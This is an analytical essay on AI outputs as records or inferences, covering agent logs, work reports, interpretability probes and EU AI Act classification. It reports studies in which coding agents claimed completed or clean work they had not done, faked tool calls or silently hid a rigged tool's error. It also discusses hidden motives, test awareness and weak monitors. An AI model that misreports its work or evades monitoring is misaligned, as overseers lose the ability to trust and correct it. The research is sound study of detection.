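Reading a number plate is among the easiest classification tasks, because the categories are letters and digits and anyone with the photograph can check the result. Flock, a US company that runs plate-reading cameras, claims 99% accuracy. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, points out that with 20 billion scans a month, this means 200 million mistakes a month.

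Most of those misreadings probably do no harm. A misfiring gunshot detector always produces a false alert, but a misread plate does so only if the wrong reading matches a plate on a police list. If one plate in 1,000 were on a list, and misreadings matched listed plates at the same rate, there would be about 200,000 false alerts a month and nearly 20 million correct ones. *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) reports what happened to one driver after a camera system wrongly marked a borrowed Range Rover as stolen.

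"Stolen" is also a different kind of label from the plate number. Hughes (2026), *Cops Ticket Insured Driver For Having No Insurance Because Flock Said So*, reports that police in Georgia ticketed a student after an alert, although she showed them valid insurance. Such an alert can be wrong even when the camera has read every character correctly, because a photograph of a car doesn't show whether its driver has insurance. A better alert would show the plate as read separately from the database entry and its date.

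Gender is harder, because observers can agree and still be wrong. Nearly everyone who sees a photograph may guess that the person is a man, and software trained on such guesses will label the person a man too. If the person is a woman, they have all been misled by her appearance. Their agreement is good evidence of how she looks to other people and weaker evidence of her gender. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidance puts emotion recognition within a high-risk area but leaves out gender classification for advertising. This is defensible because an unsuitable advert usually does little damage, but the gender label is still an inference rather than a record.

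Inferences about intent are even harder to check. One of the Commission's examples is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. When the system applies that label, no violence has happened yet that could confirm it. If a teacher steps in and no fight follows, the teacher may have prevented one, or the student may never have been about to start one. The school could keep every recording and might still not know how many of its alerts were false, because once a teacher acts on an alert, nobody can see what the student would have done otherwise.

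### Labels that can count as records

The case for treating a label as a record is strongest when people agree on the categories in advance, trained observers independently choose the same label, and the source remains available. The label "smile" can meet these conditions if coders work from a published manual and the video remains available.

Agreement needs careful measurement, because two people will agree most of the time about anything rare. If two listeners each called one sound in 1,000 a gunshot entirely at random, they would agree on 99.8% of sounds. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

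κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random listeners score zero, and perfect agreement scores 1.

Keeping the source makes it possible to repair a bad list of categories. If the city adds "firework" to its classifier next year, staff will need the old audio, not just the word "gunshot", to sort the earlier alerts again.

The observers may all share the same bias, as with gender, so the label should make a narrower claim. "People who follow this manual would code this face as smiling" can be a record even if the person is miserable, provided the software gets its label from the face. A model trained on party photographs might instead learn to write "smile" whenever it sees balloons, and still agree with the human coders on most pictures. A photograph of somebody looking bored among balloons would test for this, much as a planted typo does.

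The label "gunshot" meets the first condition, since nobody disputes what a gunshot is. It meets the second less well if trained listeners can't reliably tell a distant shot from a firework. "Loud bang at 11.42 p.m." could then be a record of the audio, but "gunshot" would remain an inference until someone found a cartridge case or a witness.

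## Reports on what an AI system did or computed

Ordinary software can keep a plain log of an AI system's actions. Logs matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, opening files and running commands. People rarely watch every step an agent takes, so they rely on the log, the reasoning the model writes as it works, summaries of that reasoning and the agent's closing report. Researchers also try to read the model's internal activity directly. These kinds of evidence are listed roughly in order of how much a model has to infer, from least to most.

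### What a log records

Logs of this kind, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, follow a simple rule of writing down the command, the time and the result whenever the agent uses a tool. Anyone could apply that rule, so a log entry is a record, but readers often conclude more from it than it establishes.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". That left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The log was accurate, but Biome can print the same line when it finds problems and fixes none of them.

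Logs also have gaps. Another agent reported that installing some software had created a file called package-lock.json. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation had succeeded, but the agent never looked in the folder afterwards, so its claim was an inference, though a very safe one. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the installer normally creates this file, but a detector they had built rejected it.

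*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used logs to determine which files an agent had read. The researchers' software, which doesn't use a model, counts a file as "touched" if a line unique to that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This establishes that some of the file reached the agent's model, but not that the model used it. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the log was a good guide to what an agent could have noticed.

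All of this assumes the agent can't write to its own log. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Written reasoning and its summaries

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The saved text is an exact record of the words the model produced, but a much less reliable account of why it gave its answer.

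*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The model always gave one. When they added a line of code to its background instructions that awarded points for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the points. Someone who had only the model's own words would not have known that the line of code mattered. The researchers knew because they had changed it and seen the answer change.

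Written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some companies show users only a summary of this text, written by another model. Suppose the reasoning reads "The Windows test keeps failing. I'll leave it out and report that everything passes." The summary might be "Chose which tests to run and drafted the report." This summary is faithful to the reasoning, but it omits the failing test and the plan to report that everything passes, which the user needed to know. The user can't notice the omission without seeing the reasoning text. Even a perfect summary may not tell the user what produced the answer,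 because the reasoning text may leave that out too.

### The agent's account of its own work

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents. In 37% of them, at least one claim conflicted with the records of the work or went beyond what those records supported. The table gives four cases from a related part of the study, in which users had challenged a report.

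| The agent reported | The records or later checks showed |
|---|---|
| The number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14 | There were six old tasks and four new ones, which makes ten |
| The requested change was "Done" | The agent had sent the change to the wrong copy of the project |
| The live service was "deployed and healthy" | The healthy result belonged to an older version |
| A plugin should "start normally" | The agent had tested it only against a stand-in for the real program, and it hung when the user tried it |

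The agents had done real work in all four cases. Before reporting "Done", the agent had passed 225 tests.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. Of these, 45 (13%) misdescribed a measurement, an action or the result of a check, and 235 (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. So most of the errors were inferences, such as "the problem is fixed", stated in the same flat tone as records, such as "I ran the tests". Roth and Ayers have the same worry about clinical notes. The proportions may be skewed, since a user is more likely to notice a program that still crashes than a miscounted list.

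Smyth and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They had 12 models carry out five kinds of review, such as a security audit, and describe how they had scoped the work. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, but in 774 of 1,140 runs the model left at least one file untouched.

| Final report | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 53% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
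| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 20% |

A false claim of a complete review is easy to refute from the log, but a failure to mention unread files is harder to catch because every sentence in the report can be true. When Grok-4.6 left files unread, it claimed a complete review in only 8 of 82 runs but did not mention the unread files in 54. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file.

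These rates come from demanding tasks that the researchers designed partly to bring out the behaviour, so they don't apply to agents' work in general. Software counted the files, but another language model judged whether each report disclosed the gap.

*MCAIR* (2026) defines the basic comparison with two yes-or-no values. φ_exec is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. A report is unfaithful when

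φ_report > φ_exec

An honest report of failure passes because both values are 0. The definition helps count false claims of success, but it would miss the miscounted tasks, because that agent had created the required task files.

A report can also give the right answer but mislead the reader about the work behind it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. This is rewriting, like correcting "prbolem" to "problem". It would satisfy a user who only wanted the answer, but a user who was testing the tool would wrongly conclude that it worked.

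Software can help check such reports because it can compare them with a log. Yang and colleagues' detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their classification of errors, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

### Probes

While a language model runs, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Software can save them exactly, but they need interpreting, like the numbers in an audio file.

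The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on another model's activations. To find out whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs, they run the model on many sentences, save the activations for each word and label each word by hand. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations and then test it on new sentences. If its predictions are accurate, they may conclude that the model represents parts of speech.

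A probe may also succeed because it has learned the answers itself. The activations for "dog" differ from those for "run", so a probe with enough capacity can memorise during training that "dog" is a noun. It then classifies "dog" correctly in the test even if the model has never distinguished nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Researchers assign every distinct word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so Hewitt and Liang attribute any success to the probe. They define

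selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a hypothetical example, two probes each label 95% of words correctly, but on random labels one scores 70% and the other 90%. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's two scores, so theirs are 25 and 5 points. The second probe's low selectivity makes its 95% accuracy poor evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective at labeling parts of speech than larger probes with similar accuracy.

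Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb in English, so the best way to do the task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The study questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to get them right.

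Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success on a task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gave all states from the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a success above a failure, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

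Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's research. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin". Researchers then replaced internal activity that seemed to represent Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

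### What the model knows and what a person would believe

Probes learn from labels that people supply, which causes a deeper problem when the model contains information that people lack. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge".

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses the example of a security system that guards a diamond. Engineers train one model, the predictor, to forecast what a camera will show after a given series of actions. To forecast well, the predictor may have to track things the camera can't show, such as whether somebody has tampered with it. The engineers then train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions by using the predictor's internal activity. For training, people provide the correct answers in situations simple enough for them to judge.

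Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. When asked "Is the diamond still there?", a direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
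| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

The engineers could stage a theft with a photograph and label it correctly. But a reporter that simulates a person who knows about that trick would also give the correct label. It would still differ from an accurate reporter on tricks that nobody has thought of, and those can't be in the training data.

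The recording question is hardest to answer here because nobody can look at the reporter's source, the predictor's internal state, and see whether the diamond is there. That is why the engineers wanted a reporter. By contrast, anyone can check the page when a model returns "problem" for "prbolem", and Chadwick could block the particles and count the reported flashes. A human simulator relies on a learned prior about people's beliefs, which gives the right answer in every case that people can check. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

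Control tasks don't solve this. A good predictor might represent both "the diamond is there" and "a viewer would think the diamond is there". A probe could read either from the activations without memorising anything, so its selectivity would be high in both cases.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes, which amounts to training for source dependence. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could treat the internal state as a random number, use it to pick one of the stories that fit the video, and report that story. Its answers would change whenever the state changed but reveal nothing about the diamond, so an output can depend on its source without being useful.

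Researchers can also create cases in which they know the hidden fact. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training questions, which cover topics such as hidden instructions and the words before or after a given point. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested oracles on different material, including secret words that researchers had trained a model to hide. This is a harder test than repeating the training questions, but a person still has to know the secret word to mark the answer.

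Oracles can also guess from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles whose scores moved by up to 10% with small changes in wording. One of these oracles answered a question about bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a remedy that samples several answers and keeps only those on which enough samples agree. This reduces invention, but the answers all come from the same model, like the repeated pictures of the masked agent's face, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

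### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried to do without a list of correct answers. Their natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

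FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. For three Claude models, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

Most of the information in the descriptions seems to lie in what the words mean, rather than in a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

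Šekrst and Geld raise the more serious objection that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Villagers may all know which house "the haunted house" is, even though it has no ghosts. Similarly, a reconstructor needs only enough information to find the right activation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports them. Before the main training, the verbaliser learns to write from another model's guesses about what a piece of text would make a model think. The researchers replaced those guesses with deliberately false ones. After training, the FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal version, yet a language model judged 99.3% of the descriptions' claims about the text implausible. The FVE probably stayed high partly because the descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction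 a great deal. Training does remove some nonsense. When the researchers ended every initial guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence soon disappeared, presumably because it was the same every time and so didn't help reconstruction.

That experiment used a small, older model, and even its normal version made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. According to the same study, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. For example, it might correctly identify a text's subject as Korean historical records but name a source that the text doesn't mention.

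Claims about the text are the easy ones to check. To test claims about the model's internal activity, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several indirect methods:

- They edited a description and used the reconstructor to turn the change into a change in the model's activations. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". After they changed this to "mouse", the model switched its rhyme about half the time.
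- They compared descriptions with other evidence. In the case of the rigged tool, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method for tracing the causes of an answer agreed.
- They looked for a cause in the training data. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The team later found training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.
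- They gave the tool to an AI auditor investigating a model with a deliberately hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

These results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as invention, but they establish less about any single sentence in a description. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often suggested that Opus 4.6 took a situation to be a test, even when the model hadn't written that it did. Such descriptions became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the activation represented only that the prompt looked artificial. There is good evidence that the model's activity differs between tests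 and ordinary use, but the claim that the model believes it is being tested remains an inference.

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirming findings by other methods. Some tools leave less room for invention. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*) applies one fixed calculation at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. It produces no sentences, but it also needs a filter for spurious words.

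According to Lindsey, Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, for example, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activity at 50 random points in each response and found signs of that suspicion less often than in the model's own words. The suspicion was missing from the translations even right next to the sentences that stated it. An alarming translation is therefore a good reason to read the transcript, but the transcript may be worth reading even without one.

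## How the EU AI Act separates processing from judgement

The EU AI Act will require only high-risk AI systems to keep logs. Two criteria largely determine whether a program is one. It must count as an AI system, which depends mainly on how its developers built it, and its provider (the company that supplies it) must intend it for a use on the Act's high-risk list. Products such as medical devices follow a separate route. Neither criterion depends directly on whether an output follows its source, so a program that copies its source incorrectly can face lighter rules than one that produces a sound opinion.

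### Software that "infers"

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply this condition mainly to how a system is built, so a trained speech recogniser counts as an AI system even if it only transcribes what a witness says.

Under the guidelines, a system can infer without learning from data. They include early medical expert systems, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge and the software drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. But they exclude a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Both programs apply rules written by people to a new case, and it is hard to see why only the first counts as inferring.

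The Act's sense of "infer" and the evidential sense come apart in both directions, as the guidelines' own examples show.

| Software | Does it "infer" under the guidelines? | Does the output go beyond the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser that copies a sentence correctly | Yes | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes |
| Database search for last month's customers | No | No |
| Dashboard of total and average sales | No | No |
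| Test of whether a poll result is statistically significant | No | Yes |
| Forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | No | Yes |

The database search is "basic data processing", which means the software follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The guidelines exclude the dashboard because such tools "simply present data in an informative way". Both exclusions fit the idea of a record, since anyone with the sales figures could redo the sums.

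Suppose 540 of the 1,000 people polled support a new road. If the whole population were evenly split, fewer than 1% of such polls would show a majority that large, so the software reports a significant result. Unlike the dashboard's output, this result is a conclusion about people who were not polled. Statisticians call the method inferential statistics, but the guidelines put hypothesis testing in the same category as the dashboard.

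They exclude the temperature forecast for another reason: a basic statistical rule performs just as well. Read literally, this would also exclude a neural network that forecast no better than an average.

### The regression problem

The most awkward exclusion concerns linear and logistic regression. Logistic regression learns from past cases how much weight to give each fact, adds up the weighted facts to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability:

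p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Suppose a council trains a logistic regression model on old benefit claims and gets s = 2 − 1.5 × (missed appointments). (The numbers are invented.) The model gives a claimant who missed one appointment a 62% chance of being eligible, and a claimant who missed two a 27% chance. Each estimate is an inference in the evidential sense, and an important one for the claimant.

According to the guidelines, such models have "the capacity to infer" but don't go beyond basic data processing. The passage comes under a heading about improving mathematical optimisation, and its examples include faster weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion applies only in that context, so a regression that helps decide who gets benefits is still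 an AI system. This reading fits the text better, but the same formula would be AI when it scores claimants and not when it allocates bandwidth. A definition that is supposed to depend on how people build software would then partly depend on what they use it for.

ICCL also argues that the guidelines contradict Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. The recital says that AI goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL reads this as requiring only one of the three, and regression involves modelling. The guidelines also suggest that long-established use of a method is a sign of basic data processing, which ICCL calls bizarre. This objection is a good one, since the age of a method has no bearing on whether its output goes beyond the data.

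For most software, it matters little whether it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under it. But a program outside the definition can't be high-risk, whatever its owner does with it. Wrongly including a speech recogniser therefore places little or no burden on its provider, but the claimant would lose the Act's protection if the council's regression were wrongly excluded.

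### Exemptions from the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing, migration, employment and the courts. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Guidance on the list is still provisional. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation ended on 23 July. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It doesn't seem to have done so yet, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no adoption among the developments up to 24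 November. The final version won't be binding either, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines.

Classification starts from the provider's intended purpose, which includes what the provider promises in its advertising. Terms of service that rule out high-risk uses don't keep a system from being classified as high-risk if the sales material promotes those uses. Requiring a person to review the output doesn't by itself prevent that classification either, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

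Article 6(3) offers a way out, which the European Commission calls a filter. A provider can exempt a system from a listed use if the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
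- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or linking documents.

The provider makes this assessment itself, but Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter may be narrower than many providers expect.

Two of the limits resemble the distinction between recording and inferring. A task is no longer procedural if it involves a "value judgement", such as sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" or giving it a score. A task is no longer preparatory if it produces a recommendation or an evaluation of the particular case. For instance, preparatory software can show a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, but not how they apply to the claimant.

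### The visa file

The draft's most detailed example is a system that handles visa applications. The table sets out what the system could do with an applicant's passport, itinerary, payslip and letter from a sponsor.

| Step | Can it benefit from the filter? |
|---|---|
| Scan the documents and convert them to text for indexing | Yes |
| Put them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" | Yes |
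| Mark exact duplicates | Yes |
| Flag an incomplete form so that staff can return it | Yes |
| Mark the payslip "less useful" | No |
| Hide the payslip, or rank it low because it seems weak | No |
| Suggest a next step or comment on the sponsor's credibility | No |

Classifying outputs by whether they can be checked against the file would separate processing from judgement in almost the same place as the Act does. Someone with the file can see whether two attachments are identical or a box is empty. Labelling a payslip "less useful" is a model judgement, because its usefulness depends on what the official needs to decide, which the payslip doesn't show.

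Text conversion can also hide a document. If the sponsor's name is Nowka and the software writes "Nowak", an official who searches for "Nowka" won't find the letter. The system wasn't designed to rank or filter documents, and its provider could still claim the exemption. The tests on archive pages showed that such substitutions happen on legible pages.

Search is also hard to classify, because the European Commission lists searching as a preparatory task but treats scoring or ranking the input as more than a narrow procedural task. A search engine that compares learned vectors scores and ranks every passage. Perhaps the difference is that in a search the official chooses the question and the software only looks for matches, whereas software that judges something "less useful" also supplies the question. That would explain why the visa example forbids ranking only when it is done "in a manner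 that evaluates". But the railway chatbot's search also started from the customer's own question, and it still left out the sentence that settled the answer.

### Profiling and split systems

The filter is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling. According to the European Commission, an evaluation always includes some prediction, assessment or judgement.

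The exclusion for profiling is the closest the rules come to the distinction between recording and inference. Sorting applicants by the birth dates on their forms adds no information about them, but sorting them by how reliable they seem adds a judgement. Purpose also matters, because grouping people by age can be profiling if an employer does it to predict who will leave soon. Software that detects departures from a pattern would normally qualify for the filter. In one example, software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring doesn't qualify because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

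Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. The draft describes a tool for judges who handle many similar cases. One part extracts facts from each claim and groups similar claims, another finds earlier decisions and their patterns of reasoning, and a third suggests text for the judgment. The part that extracts facts could be exempt on its own, but it isn't exempt within this tool because the parts jointly influence the decision. The same rule applies to AI agents that work together.

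It makes sense to assess the parts together because, as in the psychiatric note, a mistake in one part can spread to another. If the software for judges extracts the wrong date from a claim, it may find precedents that fit that date and draft a coherent judgment from them. A judge would have to go back to the claim to notice the mistake.

A component can still be exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This test may be hard to apply to a transcription program, because its provider may not know what other software will later use the transcript.

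### Transcripts and summaries in court

In its draft, the European Commission does not classify AI systems that courts use to transcribe hearings as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, while the Commission calls transcription a "largely clerical and technical task". It reaches the same conclusion when the software separates speakers, adds punctuation and corrects legal terms and names. The Commission acknowledges that errors may affect fundamental rights but holds that this doesn't change the system's purpose.

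Correcting names deserves more caution than this suggests. One common method is to make the names in a case more probable in advance. Suppose the defendant is called Keller, and a witness says she saw a man called Kellner. The sound is 10 times as likely to come from "Kellner", while the software expects "Keller" twice as strongly. The odds are

2/1 × 1/10 = 1/5

and it correctly writes "Kellner". Then the court adds the defendant's name to the vocabulary, and the software expects "Keller" 40 times as strongly:

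40/1 × 1/10 = 4/1

The transcript now places the defendant at the scene. (These numbers are also invented.) The extra vocabulary would improve most transcripts, because people in a trial usually mean the defendant, but it does harm in unusual cases, which trials are partly meant to handle.

If the court keeps the audio, people can check the transcript against it. The draft mentions software that searches a transcript to find the right place in the original recording, but doesn't make the classification depend on keeping that recording.

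The answer could change if another AI system summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments, even though the transcript stays the same. A judge who reads only the summary is less likely to notice a wrong name, and the software has chosen what the judge sees. Of the placements that involve courts, this one best fits the evidence about summaries.

The draft's treatment of chronologies is harder to reconcile with this distinction. The draft places software that builds a timeline from the evidence in a case outside the high-risk use, on the assumption that it doesn't analyse the material or draw conclusions from it. But the software has to decide which events belong on the timeline, and if one witness puts a phone call at nine o'clock and another at ten, it has to choose a time or show both. A list of every dated document would be a record, because a clerk could reproduce it from the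 file, but a "reconstructed" sequence of events may be closer to a summary.

The draft treats AI summaries of judgments and search results in a public case-law database as narrow procedural tasks. But elsewhere it says that a system is likely to be high-risk if it identifies the relevant legal aspects of its sources and summarises them for a judge. Both kinds of summary could leave out the same exception to a precedent.

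There is a reasonable argument for the difference. When software summarises a decision for a database, it isn't producing the summary for a particular dispute, so the content can't depend on which side should win. Lawyers for both sides can also read the summary and object to it. The argument is weaker for summaries of search results, because they depend on the judge's query, which could include the facts of the case.

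### Police images

Police use of AI to evaluate the reliability of evidence is also on the high-risk list. The European Commission includes software that checks whether a photograph or recording is authentic, but leaves out image enhancement, because it only helps experts by restoring or extracting data for people to examine.

If the pictures from Minneapolis had been police evidence, a program that generated a jaw for the masked agent would have fallen outside this category, because the Act's wording covers evaluating evidence. A program that flagged the jaw as fake would have fallen within it. But an enhancer that fills in what the camera didn't capture does more than restore data, and a later evaluation of the picture may depend on what it added.

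Bullet matching is a similar case. The draft describes the software, which compares the marks on a bullet with those in a database, as file handling or a database search. That description may fit the output "These marks resemble those in file 812", if the measure of resemblance is public. But police want a stronger conclusion from the search, that a particular gun fired the bullet.

The table compares several of these placements with three of the four candidate criteria. Role, the remaining criterion, is what the draft mostly applies.

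| Output | Draft guidelines | Mechanism | Dependence | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court transcript | not high-risk | inference | record, except for words that do not follow the audio | record, if the court keeps the audio |
| Summary of key arguments for a judge | may be high-risk | inference | varies from line to line | mostly record |
| Summary in a public case-law database | exempt | inference | varies from line to line | mostly record |
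| Enhanced police image | not evaluation of evidence | inference, if a learned model made it | inference where the software added detail | inference where the software added detail |
| Finding that an image is fake | high-risk | inference, if a learned model made it | record, if it tracks the tampering | inference |

The two kinds of summary differ only in how the draft treats them, so the other three criteria can't explain why it treats them differently. If the draft had applied the dependence criterion, it would probably have been stricter about enhanced images than about the software that detects fakes.

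### What it means to influence a decision

The filter exempts some systems because they typically don't "materially influence" a decision. At first this reasoning seems wrong for transcripts, since a judge who reads "Keller" may convict someone whom a judge who read "Kellner" would acquit.

The European Commission seems to count a system as influencing a decision only when its output answers all or part of a question that the official has to decide. If the question is whether Keller is guilty, "The witness is credible" answers part of it, but "The witness said Keller" does not. If influence instead covered any output that could have changed the decision by being different, the filter would exempt hardly anything, because almost any error in a case file, even a wrong page number, can change the outcome.

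This reading explains most of the placements, including the surprising exemption for software that compares a judge's draft decision with the case file and points out factual questions the judge seems to have missed. The European Commission accepts that this may involve interpreting the facts, but still allows the exemption as long as the software doesn't suggest how to answer those questions. Choosing which omissions to mention is a model judgement, but the judge has already reached a view without it and can resist an extra question more easily than a ready-made answer.

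Classifying by role also has practical advantages. A provider knows what it is selling a system for, but can't know how noisy every courtroom will be. A test of source dependence would give different results for different recordings, and perhaps for different words in one recording, which makes it a poor basis for deciding in advance which products need extra safeguards. A rule that covered every output containing an inference would be too broad, because it would include ordinary spelling correction.

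The high-risk rules also contain the Act's accuracy requirements, which the European Commission says are meant to ensure that systems perform accurately and as intended. The drawback is that a transcription program's role exempts it from these requirements, even though its only job is to be accurate. Other law may fill part of the gap, such as the duty of accuracy that Spain's data protection authority applies to transcripts. But a court that buys a transcription system can't treat its classification under the Act as evidence that the transcripts are reliable.

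### The duty to keep logs

High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor how it operates in use.

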